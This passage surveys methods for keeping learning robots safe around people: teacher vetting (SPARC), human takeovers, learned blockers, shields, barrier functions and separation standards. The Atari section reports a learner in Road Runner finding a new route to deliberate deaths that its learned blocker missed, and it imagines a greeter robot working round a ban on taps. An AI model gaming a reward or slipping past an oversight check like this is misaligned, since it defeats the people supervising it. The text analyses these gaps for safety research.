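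A related approach is to learn about each object separately. With five objects that can each be in four states, a robot has 1,024 combinations to learn about, but only 20 individual states if it considers one object at a time. Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot called Maggie that learned this way. Its designers assumed that acting on one object would not affect the robot's relation to the others, and then had to correct for exceptions, such as when approaching one object takes the robot further from another. This assumption would be risky with a group of visitors, because a joke that pleases one may embarrass her friend.

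Finally, engineers can train the robot's perception beforehand, so that the robot learns from recognised objects and events instead of raw images. However, perception that works in the laboratory can fail when the surroundings change. Cuayáhuitl trained a classifier on 310 images to tell whether a square contained a nought, a cross or nothing. When he trained it on only the 109 clean images, it was 99.9% accurate on similar images but 74% accurate on messier handwriting that included parts of the grid lines.

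Something like this happened when the robot left the office where Cuayáhuitl had trained it. He set it up in the atrium of a university building, where it played 130 visitors, including schoolchildren and parents, over four days. The light varied, and sometimes two people played at once. After each day, Cuayáhuitl improved the detection of the grid and of players' hands, and the share of moves the robot misread fell from 31% on the first day to 25%, 22% and then 10%. In games without a misreading, the robot always won or drew. The robot was restricted to empty squares, but it used the same perception to identify them, so a misreading could rule out a legal move or allow an illegal one.

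Cuayáhuitl trained the robot's policy in simulation, not through interaction with these 130 people, and left online learning for future work. The study therefore shows that a robot with many possible actions can work with the public, but it did not test whether the robot can learn safely from them.

Two papers illustrate the trade-off between how many actions a robot can choose from and how much data it needs to learn. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a robot that uses language and physical actions to help people find things at home. Because data from such interactions are scarce, its developers trained the policy in a simulator that used human data. They then tested it with people and found it usable and effective. The robot in *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) learned online in a shopping mall, but it chose among only six ways of speaking, which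 varied in speed and wordiness. Trying each of these five times in two kinds of situation takes just 60 trials. With so few options, the robot could not learn when to gesture, move closer or leave someone alone.

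## Can a person stop wrong actions before the robot carries them out?

An adult who already knows the task can oversee a robot while it learns, so that the robot doesn't have to learn from its own errors. In vetting, the adult approves or cancels each action before the robot carries it out. In a takeover, the adult watches the robot act and takes control when something starts to go wrong. Both methods can prevent errors from the first interaction onward, provided the adult recognises them in time.

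### How SPARC works

In Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies (SPARC), the program starts with no examples to learn from, so a teacher chooses the robot's actions on a tablet. The program stores each choice with the situation in which she made it, and soon begins to suggest actions. The teacher can confirm a suggestion, cancel it or pick a different action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay. She is meant to respond only to mistakes, so her work should shrink as the suggestions improve.

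In the version that Senft and colleagues tested in schools in 2019, each stored example is a triple,

(a, s′, r),

where a is the action, s′ is the relevant part of the state and r is the reward. When the teacher selects an action, she also marks on the tablet what the action depends on. Suppose she makes the robot congratulate a child who has just fed the frog, and marks the time since an animal last ate. The program stores the congratulation, the numbers that describe this time, and a reward of 1. It leaves the rest of the 210 numbers in the state blank.

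The program compares the present state with its stored triples twice a second, ignoring the blanks. For each action, it finds the most similar triple (the nearest neighbour) and uses that triple to estimate the reward the action would earn now. If the estimate is high enough, the program suggests the action. The action earns a reward of 1 if the teacher accepts the suggestion and −1 if she cancels it. If she picks a different action, the program learns only from her choice. Some numbers in the state decrease as time passes after an event, so the program can also learn when to act.

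The reward in SPARC is the teacher's judgement. A learner that used task reward would try an action and measure whether the child then fed more animals. With SPARC, the museum greeter would learn from the teacher cancelling a tap that tapping people is a bad idea, and the visitor would never feel it. SPARC also doesn't pick actions at random. But it learns the teacher's mistakes as well as her skill. If she praises children too often, the robot will too, and the children's results won't correct it.

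### A minute with the twenty-third child

The children in the study were eight to ten years old and played a game about food webs. They moved ten animals around a large touchscreen to feed them, and a round ended when three animals had run out of energy. A small humanoid robot called NAO sat on the other side of the screen and could give hints, encouragement and reminders of the rules.

Senft and colleagues published a log of the first minute with the twenty-third child. The program made eight suggestions. The teacher confirmed two, cancelled four and replaced two with actions of her own.

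The first suggestion was to congratulate the child, who had just fed a fly to the frog. The teacher cancelled it. A second and a half later, after the child had also fed the fly, she made the robot congratulate the child. She apparently objected only to the timing. Later the program suggested congratulating the child again, just before the child tried and failed to feed an apple to the grasshopper. The teacher instead made the robot move the mouse towards some wheat. The child tried the wheat on a butterfly, which didn't work, and then gave it to the mouse. The program suggested congratulating the child, and this time the teacher agreed.

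By this point the program had learned from 22 children, and the teacher still overruled six of its eight suggestions. None of the six would have done the child much harm. They were four congratulations, an encouragement and a reminder of the rules, all at moments she thought unsuitable. The teacher was vetting suggestions to improve the robot's tutoring, so the log provides little evidence of whether vetting would stop a dangerous action.

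### What the classroom study found

Senft and colleagues divided 75 children into three groups of 25. One group played with a passive robot that explained the game but gave no help. In the supervised group, a teacher used SPARC to teach the robot while it tutored. The autonomous group played last, with a robot that used the policy learned from the supervised group, and nobody vetted its actions. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the program worked or what the study was testing. She practised with two children, and the researchers then wiped the program's memory before the study began.

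Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more of the correct pairings of animal and food in each round than children with the passive robot. The supervised and autonomous groups did not differ from each other. Children with the supervised robot also kept their animals alive longer than those with the passive robot, although the overall comparison of the three groups on this measure was inconclusive.

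None of this clearly changed how much the children learned. Each child took tests on the food web before, during and after the game, and the researchers calculated what fraction of the knowledge missing at the start the child had gained. The average was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. With 25 children in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a sensible adult can approve actions that don't serve the purpose of the interaction, and a robot that learns only from that approval cannot detect this.

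The autonomous robot used the same kinds of action as the teacher and timed them similarly, but it used four of the five main kinds at different rates. Senft and colleagues suggest this is because a nearest-neighbour program relies on some stored examples much more than others. If so, a single mistaken approval could also have a large influence if it was given in a situation similar to ones that come up often.

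The study compared the learned policy only with giving the children no help. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-designed or even a random policy might have done just as well. If random hints and praise would have helped the children as much, then early errors in this game did very little harm, and the study was an easy test of a method for preventing them.

Senft and colleagues conclude that the teacher's vetting kept the robot's behaviour safe and useful from the start. No independent observers rated the robot's actions, so the conclusion rests on her judgement at the time, and she could not always judge carefully. In her diary for the third session, she wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. In the fourth, she found the robot "a bit overwhelming". Senft and colleagues report that it made suggestions too often for her to evaluate each one properly,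 and under SPARC's rules the robot carries out any suggestion she doesn't cancel in time.

The teacher's measured workload did not fall. The numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant over the 25 children. She still reported that the work became easier, and she could eventually type notes on a laptop while monitoring the tablet. Her habits seem to be partly why her workload did not fall. In the thirteenth session she noted that the robot often made good suggestions which she skipped automatically, and after many sessions she still tended to reject valid ones. Another teacher might have trusted the robot sooner, which would have reduced the work but also let more errors through.

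Winkle and colleagues (2020) later used the same general approach to teach a robot exercise coach. Coaching is a harder test of vetting than a game about food webs, because telling an exhausted runner to speed up could injure them.

### Judging an action before or after it happens

A person can also teach a robot by scoring each action after the robot carries it out. *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Senft, Baxter and colleagues, directly compares the two methods in an earlier experiment. Forty people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake, using each method three times. The robot had to complete six steps, such as putting the bowl on the table and mixing the ingredients. Some actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, ended the attempt in failure.

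In the first method, called interactive reinforcement learning, the participant gave the robot a positive or negative reward after it acted. Participants could also direct the robot's attention to an object beforehand, but they could not choose every action. In the SPARC version, the robot looked at the object or place it intended to use next and waited two seconds. If the participant did nothing, the robot carried out the action and recorded a reward of 0.25. If the participant chose another action, the robot did that instead and recorded a reward of 0.5.

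SPARC led to fewer failures during teaching, and more than half the participants taught the whole recipe without a failure in their last session with it. One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with each method, following the best possible strategy. The robot had no failures with SPARC but an average of 3.2 with rewards after the action, because even an expert could not stop it from trying new actions that were wrong.

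SPARC was also faster. Participants who began with SPARC spent a median of 9 minutes on their first session, compared with 16 minutes for those who began by giving rewards. Participants also reported about 30% less workload with SPARC. The robot could bake the cake unaided after 79 of the 120 SPARC sessions, but only one participant in eight achieved this by giving rewards.

That last figure may make interactive reinforcement learning look worse than it is. When its inventors, Thomaz and Breazeal, tested it on a similar task, 12 of 13 people succeeded. Their participants knew more about machine learning, and Senft and colleagues had to rebuild the task without the original code. But the difference in safety does not depend on the participants' skill, because someone who scores an action afterwards can only make the robot less likely to repeat it.

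The kitchen also made vetting easy, because it stayed still for two seconds while the participant decided and nobody was in it. Even so, participants sometimes let a wrong action through by accident, and the program then treated it as approved. This could trap the robot in a loop, such as moving left and right repeatedly, until the participant guided it out.

### Taking over a robot that is already moving

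Approving each action in advance works well for actions that come one at a time, such as a hint or a greeting. A robot driving down a corridor adjusts its speed and direction several times a second, too often for a person to approve each adjustment. A supervisor can instead hold a joystick and take over when the robot is about to make a mistake.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way from scratch. The wheeled robot learned to travel down a corridor 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people, using images from a colour and depth camera. Both robots learned to follow a person from about four metres away.

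Nobody wrote a reward function. The program learned from the takeovers in three ways:

- It learned to imitate what the supervisor did after taking over.
- It trained a network to give the supervisor's action a value of 1, and the action the robot had been about to take a value of −1.
- It spread these values to other moments with the same update rule as Qureshi and colleagues' handshaking robot, but without the reward r.

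Spreading the values lets the program learn from periods when the supervisor did nothing. The robot doesn't simply copy what it did in those periods, since the supervisor's inaction may only mean that nothing had gone wrong yet.

The program made five decisions a second, and 2,000 decisions, or about seven minutes of supervision, were enough to train it. The whole process took less than fifteen minutes. Peng and colleagues then tested the wheeled robot without a supervisor, 20 times on each part of the corridor task. They compared it with a program trained only to imitate a similar amount of recorded human driving.

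| Task | Learned from takeovers | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 100% | 25% |
| Pass fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Pass a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop when someone suddenly appears | 100% | 60% |

In the person-following task, the four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including those with sharp turns that nobody had shown it in training. The wheeled robot succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person moved.

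Learning this quickly leaves less time for early errors. But Peng and colleagues do not report how often the robots hit or nearly hit anyone while learning, so the study shows that robots learn efficiently from takeovers, but not how well the takeovers protected people. The finished policy was also too unreliable to run unsupervised in a busy corridor. It failed two of its 20 attempts to pass a walking person, although it may not have touched anyone, because the researchers also counted getting stuck as a failure.

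Researchers also use takeovers to train robot arms and hands. In HIL-SERL, a widely used system, an operator interrupts the robot's trial and error, and the program learns from these corrections, recorded demonstrations, and the robot's own attempts. Another method, RLIF, treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), this means RLIF doesn't have to assume that the operator's movements are close to ideal. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) extends takeover learning to a hand with 16 joints, where slight differences in a finger's timing can make an object slip.

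Takeovers can produce flawed training data. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because such robots are hard to operate remotely. It cites work in which a robot's hand jumped when control switched, which could be dangerous to someone nearby. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing methods give equal weight to every step of an attempt that succeeded after a takeover, so the program may give credit to the movements that made the operator step in.

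In these studies, robots handle objects, and operators often take over because the robot is wasting time. The studies don't measure how well the same operators would protect a patient or a child from the robot.

### Training a program to do the blocking

If a person's vetoes follow a pattern, a program could learn it and take over the job. Saunders and colleagues tested this in their Atari experiments. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A safe action replaced the blocked one, and the learning program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the person. They set it to block any action it rated as even slightly likely to cause a catastrophe, and relaxed this setting only as far as the learning program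 needed to play.

The learner mastered Pong and Space Invaders without causing any catastrophes. In Pong, the same blocker also worked with other learners, including one previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. But the blocker has to stay in place permanently, because even after mastering Pong, the learner tried to enter the forbidden area about once every hundred games.

The blocker failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was to lose a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of that level, so the learner can easily collect more points. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to catch it. The blocker didn't stop this, probably because its training examples included nothing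 like it. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no blocker.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human decisions that the blocker had learned from. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but there was still one death in 10,000 frames. The improvement shows that a few wrong labels can make the blocker much less safe.

A social robot could find similar gaps. Suppose a blocker learns to stop the museum greeter from tapping visitors on the shoulder. If touching people gets their attention, and attention earns a reward, the greeter may learn to brush against their arms instead. A blocker that had seen only taps might not recognise this as the same offence, although the human supervisor would.

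Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time a blocker needs:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was this low only because the learner was still playing badly. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with a learner that was already this careful would have required 110 days of continuous watching.

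The greeter would have the same problem. If the blocker needs 120 examples of an unwelcome tap, a robot that chooses among its twenty actions at random would provide them in about 2,400 visitors, while a robot that taps one visitor in 200 would take about 24,000. In both cases, the supervisor can intercept the taps before visitors feel them, but the better-behaved robot needs a supervisor for longer before the blocker can take over.

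Calling the supervisor only when the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation can save time. But the program that decides when to call must then catch every dangerous situation, and building such a program is almost as hard as building a perfect blocker.

Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could see coming and prevent at the last moment, so their games left out harms that build up slowly. A person could also stop a robot's tap on the shoulder at the last moment, but when a tutoring robot gives a shy child easy texts for months, no single choice of text looks wrong enough to veto.

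### Can the supervisor react in time?

A suggested action can become wrong while the teacher is deciding whether to approve it. In the published minute from the classroom, the teacher usually responded to a suggestion within three seconds, but once took six. While she was considering whether the robot should encourage the child, the child fed the fly again.

Longer delays give the supervisor more time to think but make the robot slower and more awkward. With the two-second window from the kitchen experiment, a visitor walking past the greeter at 1.4 metres a second would travel nearly three metres before the robot said good morning. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a person could keep up, but a robot's designers can't slow down the people around it.

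Takeovers have no built-in delay, so the robot is already moving while the supervisor reacts. If the supervisor takes 0.8 seconds, the average time needed to judge an observation in Pong, a robot moving at walking pace covers more than a metre. A supervisor can probably stop it from driving into someone visible from a distance, but is much less likely to stop a robot arm from hitting a hand a few centimetres away.

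### Does the supervisor notice?

Methods that learn from vetoes and takeovers usually assume that people intervene when the robot is about to make a mistake, and only then. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm that made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could push the arm to a different place at any time. Without help, the arm would have got 25% of its attempts right for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

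The researchers also varied how easy it was to guess where the arm was going. Some participants saw efficient movements, some saw movements exaggerated to reveal the target early, and some saw misleading ones.

People corrected the competent robot sooner. When the robots made exaggerated movements, people stepped in with 16% of the path left for the competent robot and 4% for the incompetent one. The pattern was similar with efficient movements. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and so object as soon as something looks wrong, but wait to correct an incompetent one until it is clearly about to fail. This is worrying for a robot that starts from scratch, since people may wait longest to correct it when it is most likely to be wrong. A late correction does no harm in a sorting task, but when a robot is moving next to a person, stepping in with 4% of the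 movement left may be too late.

People also unnecessarily corrected the competent robot in about 10% of the attempts it would have got right, compared with 2% for the incompetent robot. This looks similar to the classroom teacher's habit of rejecting valid suggestions.

Wang and colleagues also report that people overlooked 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's, but these figures don't fit the rest of their results. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those, they left about five failures uncorrected, along with roughly 16 successes that needed no correction. Failures would then make up about a quarter of all uncorrected attempts, but the paper puts this share at 4.1%. The numbers for both robots fit if the two measures were accidentally swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent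 robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, the reverse of the stated finding. Supervisors would therefore become less reliable as the robot improved, as the researchers had originally predicted, reasoning that people trust a competent robot more.

People who were paying attention and expected extra pay for each success still let some failures through. They missed more in the first half of the session, when intervention would matter most for a learning robot. Making the robot arm's movements easier to read did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether it needed correcting.

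Even an imperfect supervisor helps a lot. If a supervisor misses 4% to 7% of the taps that a randomly acting greeter chooses, the chance that the greeter taps at least one of its first fifty visitors falls from about 92% to between 10% and 16%. This assumes that misses are independent and that supervisors watch a greeter as closely as participants watched the arm. A supervisor who has spent five hours in a museum entrance hall may well miss more.

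When the supervisor's attention lapses, the result depends on what the robot does without a response. SPARC treats silence as approval, so the robot carries out a wrong action and learns that it was right. If the robot instead waited for explicit approval, it would stand still while the supervisor was distracted. That is safer for most social actions, but the supervisor would have to respond to every suggestion, including the good ones. A designer could combine the two, for instance by letting the robot wave unless someone objects but requiring approval before it touches anyone.

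### One supervisor for each robot

Schools are interested in robot tutors partly because they can't afford one-to-one teaching. But in the supervised classroom, one adult ran the robot for one child, and a second experimenter was also in the room.

A supervisor might be able to look after a few robots, but probably not more unless their suggestions become better or less frequent. In the published minute, the teacher spent a total of about 17 seconds deciding on the eight suggestions. Three such robots would take up about 52 seconds of every minute, not counting the time she needs to start actions herself, and two robots could easily need an answer at once. A minute is too short a sample for a firm estimate.

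Robot manipulation has the same bottleneck. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant supervision limits how long and how widely robots can train, because supervisors get tired, react slowly and cost money. Their system trains without a supervisor. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, keep the operator but add a program that detects when the robot is not making progress and steers it back to a more promising position. Compared with the best existing methods, this cut human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

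It is easier for a program to recognise a stalled attempt to pick something up than an insult or a frightened child. Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean less supervision. *UniIntervene++* lets a program that learns alongside the robot decide when to intervene, choose the correction and return control, but it keeps human takeover for safety. The person may have to touch the controls less than half as often, but someone still has to be watching in case a takeover is needed.

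## Can forbidden actions be ruled out by rules or proofs?

A human supervisor gets tired and sometimes reacts too late. A program can check every action a robot proposes, hundreds of times a second, without tiring. But it can rule out only what its designers have described precisely enough to compute.

### Checking an action against a list

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a stated safety condition. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a map from each state to the actions permitted there. For the museum greeter, part of the map might look like this.

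| State | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Visitor three metres away | Wait, wave, say "good morning", tell a joke |
| Visitor within arm's reach | Wait, say "good morning", tell a joke |
| Visitor on the phone | Wait |

If the policy proposes a permitted action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot takes a permitted action instead, usually the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose the greeter's policy proposes waving at someone within arm's reach, where the robot's hand might hit her. The shield blocks the wave, and the robot says "good morning" instead.

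The tap on the shoulder is not in any of the sets, so the greeter never taps anyone, not even its first visitor. This rule applies to every action, whereas a constrained Markov decision process limits average harm. The rule works only because the designers already knew that taps were unwelcome.

Some actions are harmless in themselves but lead to a situation with no safe way out, so a shield often has to look ahead. Brorholt and colleagues use a model of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. For every action, their program calculates the chance of staying safe over the next 100 steps if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It permits actions for which that chance is at least 95%. If there are none, it permits those whose chance is within one percentage point of the highest.

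A shield can fail to prevent unsafe behavior if it doesn't look far enough ahead. In one simulated test, the learner chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, while the other gave a higher reward but carried a risk of slipping. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the learner chose the risky road, and its final policy had a 40% chance of an unsafe run. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead or more, the chance was zero.

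This calculation is practical when there are few states. The largest of the five test environments had 2,000. A robot arm with six joints, each divided into 100 positions, has 10¹² possible postures, before counting its speed or anything the person does. For such robots, engineers usually work with continuous quantities such as distance and speed.

### Limiting speed as a person gets closer

A control barrier function describes safety as a number, h, that must not fall below zero. Suppose a robot has to stay at least half a metre from a person. If d is the distance between them in metres, then

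h = d − 0.5.

The robot may reduce this margin, but only at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero too, so the margin can shrink no further.

If k is 2 per second, the robot and the person may approach each other at up to 1 m/s when they are a metre apart, but at only 0.2 m/s when they are 0.6 metres apart. A safety filter changes the policy's proposed speed only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality. If the person is standing still 0.6 metres away and the policy proposes 0.5 m/s towards her, the filter reduces this to 0.2 m/s. If she is walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s.

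The guarantee fails if a wall behind the robot stops it from backing away, because then no available speed satisfies the inequality. This simple version also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A heavy arm cannot, so its designer has to include braking in the definition of h.

Safety is harder to prove mathematically when a robot touches people. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) survey methods for jobs such as grinding, inserting parts and massaging people. They point out that the equations of motion change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding, so a single barrier function often stops being valid. Contact also links position and force. A robot that tries to reach a point just beneath a hard surface can press very hard while hardly moving, so the designer has to limit force as well as distance.

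### How much room does a moving robot need?

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². Braking takes 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 seconds, so the robot needs half a second to stop. The distance required is the sum of three parts:

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
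- The robot covers 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.2 metres while braking.

The robot must therefore start to react when the person is at least 1.1 metres away. Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so stopping sooner helps more than the short distance the robot travels might suggest. At 0.25 m/s, the same robot would need about 0.36 metres.

Industrial robot standards call this approach speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, uses the same sum and assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if the system does not measure the person's speed. It adds allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far someone can reach in before a sensor detects them. With 10 centimetres of allowances, the robot in the example would need 1.2 metres. In 2025 the International Organization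 for Standardization added the specification's requirements to ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots.

The standards also allow a robot to touch people if it limits the force, an approach called power and force limiting. For sustained contact, the 2016 specification suggests maximum forces of 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. These limits concern pain and injury, so the greeter could still offend a visitor by tapping her on the shoulder with far less force than the standard permits.

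### An arm that can always stop

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield on the separation principle for a six-jointed arm that learns by trial and error. The learned policy makes slow decisions, and the shield checks them quickly:

1. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy chooses a target position for the joints, and the program plans a path towards it.
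2. Every 4 milliseconds, the program takes the next short step along this path and adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a complete stop.
3. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through during the step and the stop, and all the space the person could reach in that time if no joint of her body moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that the program verified one step earlier.

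The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. It takes a step only if the program has verified a way to stop afterwards, so it can always stop safely. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so it holds even for a policy that chooses actions at random.

The frequent checks let the arm work much closer to people. A single check before each 200-millisecond decision would have to allow for the person moving up to 40 centimetres in any direction during that time. Hard braking also helps. The arm normally accelerates gently to protect its joints, but in an emergency it brakes five times as hard, so it can stop from top speed in a little over 0.2 seconds instead of more than a second.

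To make this fast enough, the program represents the arm and the person as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. It can quickly calculate whether two capsules overlap, and a check takes half a millisecond on average.

Thumm and Althoff trained the arm in simulation, with and without the shield. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions while a person worked at the same table. In the other, the person stood in the arm's most direct path.

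| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets: dangerous collisions | About 20% of attempts | None |
| Random targets: success after training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | Nearly every attempt at first, about 25% later | None |
| Person in the way: success | Did not learn to reach the target | Learned to go round the person |

In the first experiment, the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. In the second, the shield made learning possible, because each collision ended an attempt and the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to find a way round the person.

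The shield prevents a moving arm from hitting someone, but a person can still walk into the arm after it has stopped. With random targets, this ended about 10% of the shielded arm's attempts. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

The person in the simulation was a recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. The program slightly varied the recording's starting time and position, but the figure never reacted to the arm. Training lasted up to 600,000 decisions, or about 33 hours of movement, and no real person was near a robot. The absence of collisions shows that the shield worked when its assumptions held. Thumm and Althoff left tests on real robots for future work.

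A robot can't hand anyone a tool if its shield always stops it before contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of eight simulated tasks for comparing learning programs, therefore adds a mode that permits contact but first slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second. At that speed, the robot takes ten seconds to move 5 centimetres, so in a handover the person will probably have to close the gap. Low speed also doesn't limit how hard the robot presses if it traps a hand against a table. Thumm and colleagues planned to add a controller that yields under pressure.

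### Making every available action a permitted one

Thumm and Althoff's policy can output any movement, and the shield intervenes when necessary. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") instead changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that each one corresponds to a movement that respects the constraints.

In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), the method's developers explain the idea with a point on a sphere. The point stays on the sphere if it always moves tangent to the surface, so the policy can choose any tangent direction, even at random.

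A rule such as "stay at least 20 centimetres away" permits a whole region, so ATACOM first has to turn it into a surface. Write the rule as c(q) ≤ 0, where q is the position of the robot's joints. The original method introduces an extra variable, μ, and requires

c(q) + ½μ² = 0.

The term ½μ² is the margin left before the robot breaks the rule. It cannot be negative, so c(q) cannot be positive while the equation holds. The robot moves only in directions that keep the equation true.

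For one joint moving straight towards its limit, this can turn a proposed speed v into

v × μ² / (1 + μ²).

The joint moves at 80% of the proposed speed when μ is 2 and at about 1% when μ is 0.1, and it stops at the limit. Movement parallel to the limit doesn't slow down, so an arm can move just above a table without hitting it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, improved the formula so that it hardly affects the robot's speed when the robot is far from a limit. They also extended the method to obstacles that the robot doesn't control, such as people. The program estimates how fast a person is moving and adds a compensating movement, so the arm gives way as the person approaches. A neural network estimates the distance from points along the arm to the surface of the person's body in its current posture.

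Liu and colleagues tested this with TIAGo++, a mobile robot with arms, which had to deliver a cup without spilling it while a person moved at the same table. The robot learned in simulation from about 18,000 recorded positions of a person who paid no attention to it. Over two million training steps, the arm collided about nine times on average, although this varied widely between runs. If the simulation ran at 30 steps a second, as in the paper's other arm tasks, the arm collided roughly once every two hours of movement.

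Liu and colleagues then tested the finished policy on the real robot in 25 trials. They told the person to ignore the robot and look at a phone while reaching for an object. The robot never touched the person, and its closest approach averaged 18.5 centimetres. It spilled the cup, which held sugar instead of water, in one trial, for a success rate of 96%.

These results are encouraging, but 25 trials are too few to establish that collisions are rare. A robot that hit someone in one trial in nine would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 trials without a collision. The robot also wasn't learning during the trials. Liu and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a real robot impractical, because it would take too long, someone would have to reset the scene after every attempt, and random movements could strain the motors.

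ATACOM's guarantee is also weaker than that of a verified stop. Its developers acknowledge on Robohub that small violations are unavoidable because a digital controller moves in short steps. A straight step along a tangent ends slightly off the sphere, and a correction then brings the robot back. They also acknowledge that the method checks only the present moment. If two people reach across a table from opposite sides, an arm could avoid each of them and still end up with nowhere to go.

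### What a proof assumes

A proof of safety applies to a mathematical description of the robot and the person, so it is only as good as that description.

Both methods assume correct sensing. Thumm and Althoff's needs the position of every human joint to within a known error, and Liu and colleagues' needs perfect perception. In the TIAGo++ trials, a motion capture system supplied the person's position, but a museum can't easily track every visitor that way. Thumm and Althoff's method also works with simpler sensors, such as light curtains, which detect when someone crosses a line. But the robot must then be more cautious, because it can't tell where in the area the person is.

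Such a proof also assumes a limit on how people move. In the separation example, if the person runs at 3 m/s instead of walking at 1.6 m/s, the robot would need 1.8 metres to stop in time. If it starts to react at 1.1 metres, it will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when they collide. Assuming a higher speed would cover this case, but the robot would then stop for people who are only walking past.

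The robot must also move as the model predicts. Thumm and Althoff's basic method assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although they point to an extension that allows for deviations. A worn brake or an unexpectedly heavy load could make the stopping distance longer than calculated.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the proof covers only the harm its designers described. For example, a stationary arm satisfies the separation rule while it holds a hot drink over someone's lap.

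### Shields that learn their own model

Designers can often list what might happen after each action without knowing how likely each outcome is. Much of the 2026 research on shields therefore estimates these probabilities from data.

The difficulty is that a small sample says little about rare harm. Suppose the greeter's shield may permit a joke only if it upsets at most 5% of visitors. After n jokes that upset nobody, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

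1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If a robot tells a joke ten times without upsetting anyone, the upper confidence limit on the chance that the joke upsets someone is still 31%. The limit falls to 5% only after 72 tellings without an upset. A cautious shield that requires a limit of 5% would therefore block the joke until then, but the robot can't collect those 72 results while the joke is blocked.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by collecting the data beforehand in a simulator. Their program uses the same kind of interval and assumes the worst probabilities within it. They tested it on three simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not construct a shield. With somewhat more, the shield met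 the safety target but the learner earned lower rewards, which rose as more data were added. Learners with shields that used only the most likely estimate of each probability often earned more, but frequently missed the safety target when data were limited.

Brorholt and colleagues start without such a data set, and their program updates its estimates and its shield while the learner explores. They compare two ways of dealing with uncertainty. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be 30%, while an optimistic shield permits it because the risk could be 10%.

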